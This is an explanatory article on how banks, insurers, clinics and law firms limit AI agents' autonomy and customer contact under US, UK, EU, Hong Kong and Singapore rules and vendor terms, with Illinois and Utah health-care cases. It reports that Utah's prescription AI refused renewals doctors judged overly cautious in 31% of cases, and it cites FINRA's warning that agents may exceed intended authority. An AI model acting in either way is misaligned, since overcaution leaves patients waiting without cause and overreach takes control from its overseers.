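# Limiting what AI agents may do, and whom they may contact, in regulated services

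## What is restricted, and what the restriction replaces

Banks, insurers, clinics and law firms that use AI agents have to decide how much the agents may do before a member of staff steps in. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools, such as databases, email or payment systems, to reach a goal. A plain text generator only produces text for its user to act on, while an agent can look up an account, find that the bank charged a fee twice, issue the refund and write to the customer. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, Ruppert adds that agents do this without predefined rules, which separates them from older office automation.

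Some firms bar the AI agent from changing anything and from writing or speaking to customers, and staff use what it finds. Whether both restrictions make sense depends on what the law already requires, how well people check AI output, how often the agent makes mistakes, and what customers gain or lose when a machine answers them.

### Two permissions

A firm can allow an AI agent to take independent action without allowing it direct contact with customers, or the reverse. Discussions of AI "autonomy" tend to treat these two permissions as one. Independent action is a change the agent makes without a person's prior approval, such as a refund, a payment or an account block. Direct contact is a message or call from the agent that reaches a customer without a member of staff reviewing it first.

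A bank can let an AI agent act independently without letting it contact customers directly. For example, an agent that monitors card payments might block a card at three in the morning after seeing purchases that look like theft, leaving a member of staff to phone the customer later that morning. An insurer might do the reverse with a website chatbot, letting it tell customers which documents a claim needs but giving it no access to the claims system, so it can't change any records.

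When a bank's agent blocks a card by mistake, the customer can't pay at the till, but the bank can lift the block in seconds once it knows. A wrong answer from an insurer's agent doesn't change the insurer's records, but the customer may act on it and miss a deadline, and the insurer may never find out.

Ruppert lists conversational agents and fraud-detection agents as separate types. But the conversational agents he describes also execute tasks, so a firm that buys a "chatbot" may get one product with permission both to converse and to execute tasks, and have to switch one of those permissions off.

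### Four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to say that the bank charged a late fee in error. Under **full autonomy**, the AI handles every case without routine human checks: it finds the payment record, refunds the fee and replies. Under **bounded autonomy**, it does this only within set limits, such as refunds below $50 on accounts with no fraud warning, and passes other cases to staff. Under **prior approval**, it prepares the refund and the reply, but a person must approve both before they take effect. Under **internal assistance**, it gives staff the payment dates and the relevant clause of the fee policy, and a clerk decides the case, enters the refund and writes the reply.

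| | No direct contact | Direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| **No independent action** | Internal assistance; prior approval | The chatbot that only answers questions |
| **Independent action** | The agent that silently blocks cards | Bounded autonomy (within limits); full autonomy (in every case) |

A human *in* the loop decides on each output before it takes effect, usually through prior approval. A human *on* the loop watches the running system and can step in, but doesn't approve each output. Bounded autonomy often comes with a human on the loop.

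### Doing the work instead of judging it

Internal assistance and prior approval share a cell of the grid because neither lets the AI act or speak unchecked. Firms nonetheless offer internal assistance as a substitute for the human in the loop because they worry that the human may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments can test this by measuring the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that a human reviewer finds and corrects. If the catch rate is low, prior approval adds a signature but corrects few of the AI's errors.

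With internal assistance, staff work out the answer themselves instead of reviewing one. A reviewer starts from a finished answer and looks for a reason to reject it, and on a busy afternoon it is quickest to approve. The clerk handling the late fee has no finished answer to approve, so he or she has to read the payment dates, compare them with the policy and come to a view before anything leaves the bank.

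This difference is real but fragile. If the agent retrieves the wrong payment date, the clerk's reasoning will be sound but based on a false fact. The arrangement also easily turns back into the one it replaces. Once the tool recommends a decision or drafts a reply, a clerk who accepts it is a reviewer again, whatever the firm's policy calls the job.

Morgan Stanley's plans fall near the line between internal assistance and prior approval. Cyber Daily's *51% of banks boosting productivity with pilot AI* (2026) reported that the bank was preparing agents to send financial advisers "reminders or recommendations" about their clients. A reminder that a client's bond matures on Friday is internal assistance. A recommendation to move the money into a particular fund is closer to finished work, because it leaves the adviser with less to do beyond approving or rejecting it. NatWest's complaints tool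 raises the same issue. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* reported in December 2025 that the bank was testing agents that investigate and analyse cases. This is internal assistance if a complaint handler uses the findings to write the decision, but prior approval if the agent writes the decision and the handler signs it.

Banks themselves report some unease about the reviewing role. In KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking* (2026), 41% of executives named human oversight skills (judgment and knowing when to escalate) among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. That figure reflects executives' opinion of their own workforce, not how many errors reviewers miss.

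### Why regulated services are different

An agent's mistake can put a regulated firm's licence at risk, whereas a shop whose agent refunds the wrong person loses a little money. Banks need authorisation to take deposits, investment firms need it to give certain kinds of advice, and doctors and lawyers hold licences in their own names. An agent's message can move from unrestricted information to a regulated activity within a sentence. "Your account pays 2%" is information, but "You should move your savings into this fund" may be advice that only an authorised adviser can give.

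These firms also have duties to their customers beyond those in their contracts. In Britain, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for their areas. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that the regulator would apply both sets of rules to agentic AI.

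A firm also cannot transfer its responsibility to the software or its maker. *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit cybersecurity body, states that delegating a task to an agent does not shift legal liability from the regulated institution to the model provider or the cloud vendor. Ruppert similarly writes that existing rules for US brokers continue to apply when they use generative AI.

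Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, wrote in its June 2026 report that as AI moves "from recommending to acting", risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system, as CIO Dive reported. Suchitra Nair of Deloitte gave Reuters the example of many agents reacting to the same market signal, moving deposits at once and speeding up a bank run. A bank that bars its own agents from acting independently has little protection against such a run if its competitors' agents can still do so.

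### How far firms have gone

The Cloud Security Alliance reported in a press release of 9 June, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), that 62% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those had given the agents some form of autonomy. CIO Dive repeated both figures.

In the full report, 7% of organisations with agents gave them no autonomy, and 55% allowed "limited" autonomy, in which the AI performs tasks under active human oversight. The report calls this the classic human in the loop. Another 33% let agents act independently in low-risk situations, and 5% let them do so for critical actions. So most of the 93% that gave agents some autonomy still kept them under active human oversight. The two groups that allowed independent action make up 38% of organisations with agents. Since 62% of the whole sample has agents, that is just under a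 quarter of the sample.

Even this finding calls for caution, and the Alliance itself advises readers to treat the survey's results as directional. It collected 340 responses online between 15 January and 1 March 2026 from professionals recruited through its membership, partner organisations and industry events. The survey counted people rather than organisations, so one large bank could appear several times. Some respondents came from cloud providers and regulators, and the definition of an agent included simple task bots. Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents.

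The best recent evidence comes from a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results for those 105 firms. About 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them for decision support, which is roughly internal assistance. Agents that need human approval for certain actions were reported by 22% of firms, while 46% had agents that can execute actions within predefined rules and 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. These categories overlap because a firm may run several agents on different terms.

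The British figures also roughly separate the two permissions. Sixteen per cent of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used them, or planned to in the coming year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Firms seem more willing to let agents communicate with customers than move money. But 46% already permit some kinds of action under fixed rules, so a blanket bar on independent action would be stricter than their current practice.

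These answers are self-reported by firms willing to fill in a long form, and the regulators do not present them as representative of the whole sector. The surveys also define terms differently. In the British survey, "conditional autonomy" means that a person must approve certain actions, whereas in the Alliance's it means that the AI acts alone when the risk is low. *An eye on AI in financial services*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a third survey, a global one, in which only around 21% of financial firms were beyond the pilot stage with agents. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition, and the range from 21% to 80% supports that advice.

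The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asks business leaders directly about prohibitions in its surveys. In its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Banking Q1 2026* (2026), 67% of US banking leaders had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not make decisions autonomously. Across all industries, KPMG put the share with such prohibitions at 49% in September 2026, up from 43% in an earlier round that Cybersecurity Dive covered. The April and May round polled 204 US executives and business leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and bankers are only part of such a panel.

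Quarterly changes in subgroups that small mean little. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports a rise from 22% to 67% in one quarter. The figure is for technology companies, despite a headline about JPMorgan Chase, and it is hard to believe that so many of them rewrote their policies in three months.

A bigger limitation is that the question does not distinguish a bank that forbids one use from a bank that forbids them all, so the 67% cannot show how many have adopted internal assistance across the board. The prohibitions that firms describe publicly are often narrow. For example, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. That prohibition does not show what the same firms allow in customer service or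 the back office.

Bankers surveyed by KPMG also use the term "human in the loop" loosely. In the first-quarter survey, 76% described their approach this way, by which KPMG meant that a person validates outputs "but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". An agent could therefore take several steps inside the bank's systems before anyone checked. A firm that wants prior approval has to specify which actions need a person's approval first.

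### A bank desk

To show the scale of these choices, this section uses a hypothetical bank that handles 10,000 customer requests a month about disputed fees, lost cards and payments that have not arrived. Each request takes a member of staff 12 minutes, and staff time costs $40 an hour. Each request therefore costs $8, and the monthly total is 2,000 hours, or $80,000.

Internal assistance can shorten those 12 minutes, because the clerk no longer has to search three systems for a payment date, but a person still spends some time on every request. Under prior approval, staff instead spend time reading and approving what the AI prepared. Under bounded autonomy, the AI handles some requests alone and staff handle the rest, which are probably harder. Under full autonomy, the AI handles every request. The $80,000 covers only staff time, so the saving from any of these arrangements still has to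 pay for the software and for mistakes that reach customers.

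## Checking what financial rules already forbid or require

Before the bank chooses an arrangement for its 10,000 monthly requests, it has to find out which arrangements it may use. It needs to check whether the task needs a licence, whether the customer has a right to deal with a person, whether its supervisor expects human review, and whether the AI supplier's contract requires that review.

Laws, supervisory guidance and supplier contracts carry different weight. A bank that breaks binding law risks fines and lawsuits. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice, and a bank may depart from it if it can defend its own approach. A contract binds only the parties, but a supplier can withdraw its model from a bank that ignores the terms. A compliance team that treats all three as regulation can mistake a supervisor's suggestion for a ban, or overlook a supplier's clause that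 is stricter than the law.

### What a licence requires

A bank can state a balance or refund a fee under the permission it already holds. Investment advice generally requires a further permission in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Hong Kong and Singapore, and a firm licensed for something else may not have it. A chatbot that gives advice instead of just information can put such a firm in breach.

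A licence doesn't necessarily require a human adviser, though. Robo-advisers, which use software to propose a portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire, have worked under ordinary investment licences for over a decade. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which is binding, a firm that advises through an automated system remains fully responsible for whether the advice suits the client. Singapore's 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services also cover advice with little or no human involvement. In finance, the firm usually holds the licence, whereas laws on therapy, prescribing and legal work often require an individual to hold it.

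### The American framework for bank examiners

Federal banking law has no general requirement that a person approve what an AI agent does. The closest thing to a statement on the subject is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued to its examiners on 4 November. Following an executive order that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers today's chatbots and agents.

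The OCC's main principle here is that controls can rise with the harm a failure would cause, so higher-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. It suggests that banks classify risk by the consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank hands over. These factors matter more than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

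This example supports the distinction between independent action and internal assistance. Without that distinction, a bank might put its best safeguards around its most impressive model and barely check a script that can move money. The OCC doesn't conclude that the script must be barred from acting. The bank could give it a $50 limit, add a second check on the payee or have a person watch it, and then judge the remaining risk.

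The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, with definitions of the tiers. "Illustrative" matters here, because no bank has to adopt them. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the factors relevant to classification include:

- the consequence of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it
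- the impact on customers and on the bank's finances
- how much autonomy the system has and which permissions it holds
- how sensitive its data are, and whether anyone can explain its output
- where the system comes from and what other systems depend on it

At the hypothetical bank's service desk, these factors separate requests that are similar from a software standpoint. An agent that refunds a $30 fee has a narrow permission, and the loss from one mistake is small. An agent that resends a missing payment could send the money to a thief, and the bank may not get it back. A balance query involves no action, but the agent needs access to sensitive data and must verify who is asking. Putting all three in one tier because they run on the same model would ignore the factors the OCC cares about.

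The framework uses the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" in nearly the same way as banks do. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a person on the loop needs "authority and practical ability to intervene". An employee who watches a dashboard but has to email another department to stop the agent would probably not qualify. The level of human involvement may depend on consequence, autonomy, reversibility and volume, so the framework does not treat prior approval as appropriate for every output.

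Before deployment, a bank may also document what the agent should and should not be used for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and what should trigger human review or suspension. Even a bank that bars independent action would benefit, because its IT department can't easily tell from a policy against "autonomy" which permissions to remove.

### How much force the framework has

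The framework uses the word "may" throughout. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), which draws on the agency's releases, reports that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank does not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

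Under a separate US regulation, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with any guidance, and the OCC may not bring an enforcement action on that basis. Examiners can still cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, went further by adopting standards that focus examiners more on material financial risks than on process and documentation.

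A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Its examiner will have read it, and Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients as an insight into what that examiner may consider. The bank also has an enforceable obligation to operate safely and soundly, so if an agent pays thousands of false refunds, the OCC can act on the losses without mentioning the framework. A compliance officer can correctly say that the OCC looks for stronger control where an agent moves money, but not that the OCC requires prior approval.

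Consumer law adds firmer duties. Under Regulation E, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error in an electronic transfer, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant the specific main reasons, at least on request. Both rules govern the result, and neither requires a human to make the decision. Regulation B is still awkward for an agent built on a language model, because the model can write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with why the loan was refused. A lender that lets an agent refuse loans on its own therefore needs a record of the factors that decided each case.

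### The gap in the model risk guidance

Banks have long had a separate discipline for checking statistical models, such as those that score borrowers. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on it, which had shaped model validation since 2011. The OCC published the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), OCC Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve published the same text in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2.

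The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The simple payment agent in the OCC's November example might therefore be excluded for either reason, even though the OCC thinks it could be riskier than the drafting tool.

Suppose an agent refuses a loan after consulting a conventional credit score. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that fetched the score, read the application and wrote to the customer. A bank that validated only the scoring model would have tested only one step of the process.

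The agencies recommend that banks use their broader risk management and governance practices for tools this guidance does not cover, including agentic AI, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

More may follow, since the agencies said in April that they planned a formal request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of lenders and noted that such a request imposes no new rules. US supervisors are asking more about AI while giving examiners less room to criticise procedure. A bank that writes a permanent ban into its policy because it expects regulators to demand one soon has little evidence for that expectation.

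### FINRA's warnings on agents

Brokers face more specific duties. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority their user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. They may also lack the specialist knowledge a task requires. FINRA suggests, but does not require, that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to log the agent's actions and how to restrict them. Ruppert's later article on agents also carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

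The FINRA rules behind the suggestions do bind brokers. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. Ruppert notes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on, so a system designed around human brokers may not be enough. A supervisor can ask a broker why he recommended a fund, but needs the prompt, the retrieved data and the model version to review an agent's recommendation. FINRA's suggestions include storing the prompt and the model version, but not the retrieved data.

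FINRA Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, if it recommends an investment or promotes a product. "Retail communication" means written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A one-off reply to a single client usually counts as correspondence, which the firm can supervise without approving each message. But if an agent sends substantially the same fund recommendation to 26 retail clients within 30 days, those messages may together count as a retail communication, even if nobody planned a campaign. A broker that lets an AI agent contact clients directly therefore needs to count similar messages as well as check individual ones.

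FINRA has found that firms mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, which are internal tasks. The rules make such tasks the easiest place to begin, though they have not forced firms to begin there.

### Britain: duties without an AI rulebook

The FCA regulates AI through principles that apply whatever technology a firm uses, rather than through a separate rulebook. The main ones are the Consumer Duty and the personal accountability of senior managers. Both are binding, but neither lists the tasks an agent may or may not perform, so a British bank cannot look up whether a £50 refund needs a signature. The bank has to decide whether customers will get good outcomes and be able to show its reasons.

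A customer who disputes a fee, for example, has often made a complaint under the FCA's rules, which require the firm to investigate competently, diligently and impartially. The rules do not require a person to investigate, so an agent that checked the fee properly could comply. Having a clerk approve a template might not be enough.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's data protection restrictions on automated decisions but kept safeguards for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which will often include loan refusals. The customer can contest such a decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a bank cannot avoid the safeguards by having an employee add a nominal signature.

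The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 and published it that summer. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the review recommends that the FCA monitor the shift to more autonomous AI, adapt its frameworks where necessary, and consider whether the boundary of regulation still fits AI intermediaries. It also proposes groundwork on permissions, authentication and consumer control for "agentic finance".

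The review recommends that the FCA build its own AI-enabled, agentic model of supervision, using AI more actively to supervise firms and detect risks. If it does, it will probably want firms' records in machine-readable form, which will be easier for a bank that has kept good logs of its agents than for one that has only signed approvals.

These are all recommendations to the regulator, and they have less force than guidance to firms, which the FCA has promised separately in the form of examples of good and poor practice. The review doesn't support the claim that British rules forbid independent action, but it doesn't give firms a safe harbour either. Some firms may prefer a ban simply because it is easier to explain to a supervisor than a set of limits, and their boards ought to recognise that this is a reason of convenience.

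### The European Union: a right to a person

The EU comes closest to giving customers a general right to human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Answering a balance query involves no such decision, and a decision about a small refund will rarely have effects that significant.

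Article 22 allows a firm to make the decision automatically only if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has given explicit consent. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An agent can therefore decide on loans within limits, but those limits must include a way for the customer to reach a person with the power to change the decision.

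The Court of Justice of the EU made the article harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it would not reveal how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person.

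In SCHUFA, the court rejected an argument that many firms make about their reviewers, that the machine only recommends and a person decides. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, but the reasoning probably extends to a bank's own agent. If the agent recommends refusal and loan officers nearly always follow it, a court could find that the recommendation was the decision. Requiring prior approval would not help the bank then, but limiting the agent to internal assistance would, provided that it supplies the income figures and payment history without a verdict and the officer really weighs them. A bank that wants to rely on its officers' judgment should keep evidence of it, such as records of how often they depart from the recommendation and why.

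The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for consumer loans. It gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if that processing is not the sole basis. Applicants can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. A lender must provide this even if an officer carefully reviews every application, and it needs staff who can reopen a case on its merits.

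EU Directive 2023/2673, which applies from 19 June 2026, covers financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, including online. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice to explain the product, the consumer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The firm may let a chatbot make the first contact, so EU law does not forbid direct contact in itself, but a firm that offers only the chatbot breaks the rule.

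Article 14 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding the system's output and stopping it. In finance, high-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but AI for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. Article 14 doesn't normally apply to an agent that refunds fees.

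The Act's original start date for these duties was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments, moves it to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance uses. A lender planning a system to run for several years should design for Article 14 now, but it can't yet cite the article as the reason for a restriction. The Act's separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, was not postponed in the same way and affects every customer chatbot.

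### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's supervisors have written more specifically about customer-facing generative AI than American or British supervisors have. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued a circular on consumer protection in August 2024. The HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of a customer-facing deployment to make sure the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading. It also expects them, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out of the AI and ask for human intervention.

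The HKMA's phrase "early stage" implies that the restriction is temporary, so a permanent bar would be stricter than the circular requires. A bank can begin with prior approval, measure the errors and then loosen control. The circular leaves it to the bank to show that it is ready to do so.

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which supervises investment firms, set firmer expectations in its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. The SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and firms must warn users that they are dealing with AI whose answers may be wrong. The circular is not a statute, but a licensed firm would find it difficult to justify ignoring it. Of the supervisory texts compared here, it comes closest to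 a rule against direct contact between AI and clients, but it applies to advice and would not stop a broker's chatbot from giving a customer the opening hours or the status of a transfer.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. Under these, customers should have channels to question AI-driven decisions that affect them, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025, MAS proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and agents. Firms would match their controls, including human oversight, to how much each use of AI matters. MAS took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued. Neither the principles nor the proposal requires prior approval for every customer message.

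Singapore also published a voluntary, cross-industry framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to set checkpoints at which a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. The OCC's principle is similar. Under both, a person approves the step where a mistake would be expensive, and the steps before it can run unattended.

### The supplier's terms

A bank that complies with the law and guidance may still face a stricter condition in its contract for the model. The version of Anthropic's usage policy in force from September 2025 sets special requirements for consumer-facing uses in finance, including investment advice, loan approvals and judgments of creditworthiness. A qualified professional in the field must review the advice or decision before the firm finalizes it or sends it out, and the firm must disclose its use of AI. These requirements don't apply to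 business-to-business uses.

OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit and other financial activities, without human review. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions made without human supervision in fields such as finance and insurance if they materially harm a person's rights. A human on the loop could satisfy Google's requirement but not Anthropic's, which requires review before the output goes out.

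Federal law would let an American lender refuse a loan automatically if it gave proper reasons, but Anthropic's terms require a qualified professional to review the decision first. A call-centre clerk who approves investment advice would not meet the terms, because the reviewer must be a qualified professional and not just any person.

Many banks have no contract with the model's developer. They buy a chatbot from a vendor that runs it on a model rented through a cloud provider, and the developer's conditions may reach the bank through those two other contracts. The bank should ask the vendor which model it uses and which policy applies, and ask again when the vendor changes models. Developers also revise these policies, so a check made at purchase can go out of date even if the law doesn't change.

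### What remains open to a bank

None of these regimes forbids or requires internal assistance. Rules that call for human involvement usually require a person to give prior approval or to be available on request. A bank that bars its AI agents from taking any action or contacting any customers therefore goes beyond what the rules require, and it needs another reason for the ban, such as evidence that its reviewers miss too many errors.

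The table shows the most freedom each regime seems to leave a firm using generative AI. "Up to bounded autonomy" includes internal assistance and prior approval. This label applies where customers can insist on a person, because some cases must then pass from the AI to a person. It also applies to investment advice, because a firm's duty to supervise is hard to reconcile with having no routine human check. National or state law may be stricter, and every entry assumes the firm holds the necessary licence.

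| | Balance query | Refund of a small fee | Loan refusal | Investment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | All four | All four; deadlines for disputed transfers (law) | All four, with specific reasons (law) | Up to bounded autonomy; for brokers, prior approval of recommendations to more than 25 retail investors (law) |
| **Britain** | All four | All four; proper investigation of complaints (law) | Up to bounded autonomy, with a person on request (law) | Up to bounded autonomy (law) |
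| **European Union** | All four, with notice that it is AI (law) | All four, with the same notice (law) | Up to bounded autonomy if an Article 22 exception applies, with a person on request (law) | Up to bounded autonomy, with a person on request in online sales (law) |
| **Hong Kong** | Prior approval at first, then up to bounded autonomy (guidance) | Prior approval at first, then up to bounded autonomy (guidance) | Prior approval at first, then up to bounded autonomy with human intervention where practicable (guidance) | Internal assistance or prior approval (guidance) |
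| **Singapore** | All four | All four, with proportionate controls (guidance) | Up to bounded autonomy, with a route to appeal (guidance) | Up to bounded autonomy (law and guidance) |
| **Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms** | All four | All four, if the decision is not high-stakes (contract) | Internal assistance or prior approval (contract) | Internal assistance or prior approval, with a qualified professional (contract) |

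## Comparing bans and conditional permissions in health care and law

Financial rules let banks choose among the four arrangements for most tasks. In health care and law, legislators and regulators have sometimes made the choice themselves. Illinois bans AI from conducting therapy, while Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions under supervision that loosens in stages. The solicitors' regulator in England has licensed a firm whose AI pursues small debts. California reserves one kind of insurance decision for clinicians but does not restrict insurers' chatbots.

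### Illinois: no AI in the conversation

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, took effect on 1 August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or interact with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication". AI may produce treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them.

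The Act therefore bars AI from acting independently in therapy or contacting clients directly, but allows AI-generated plans with prior approval. In one respect it is stricter than a rule limiting AI to internal assistance, because a professional may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and the Act makes no exception for a tool that reports only to the therapist. Software that listened to a session and warned the therapist that the client sounded suicidal would arguably break the law.

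Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A clinic's chatbot is allowed to remind a client about an appointment, but if she replies that she can't face leaving the house, a sympathetic answer may be illegal.

Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping, therapy notes and finding referrals, and they remain fully responsible for it. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first give the client written notice and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

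Illinois's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm. No fine is widely known. The law has had a more visible effect on supply. The start-up Slingshot AI closed its therapy chatbot, Ash, to Illinois users in 2025.

The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that the law doesn't cover its product. The Act's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the limits apply to psychiatrists.

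### Utah: permission in stages

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah has waived its own rule for one company, Doctronic, under a programme for supervised AI trials. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

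Patients verify their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks a prescription database for a newer prescription. If the case fits the guidelines, the system can authorise a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

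The list of about 190 drugs covers common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

Under the original agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. They would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before moving to the next phase, and the office must approve the move. Under the old count, 250 blood-pressure renewals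 could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. The state also removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

The early results come from Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal.

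Doctronic publicly cites the 97% figure, which is generous because it counts a renewal as a failure only if two doctors reject it. Legion Health, which runs a similar Utah pilot, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet either threshold. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement rates as a benchmark but doesn't set a number.

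Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a doctor, but it would also change the system whose safety the first reviews were meant to establish.

Later figures suggest that the AI has had little chance to act alone. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, reports data that journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made from January to September. If "completed" means that the patient received the prescription, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. In 13 reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety.

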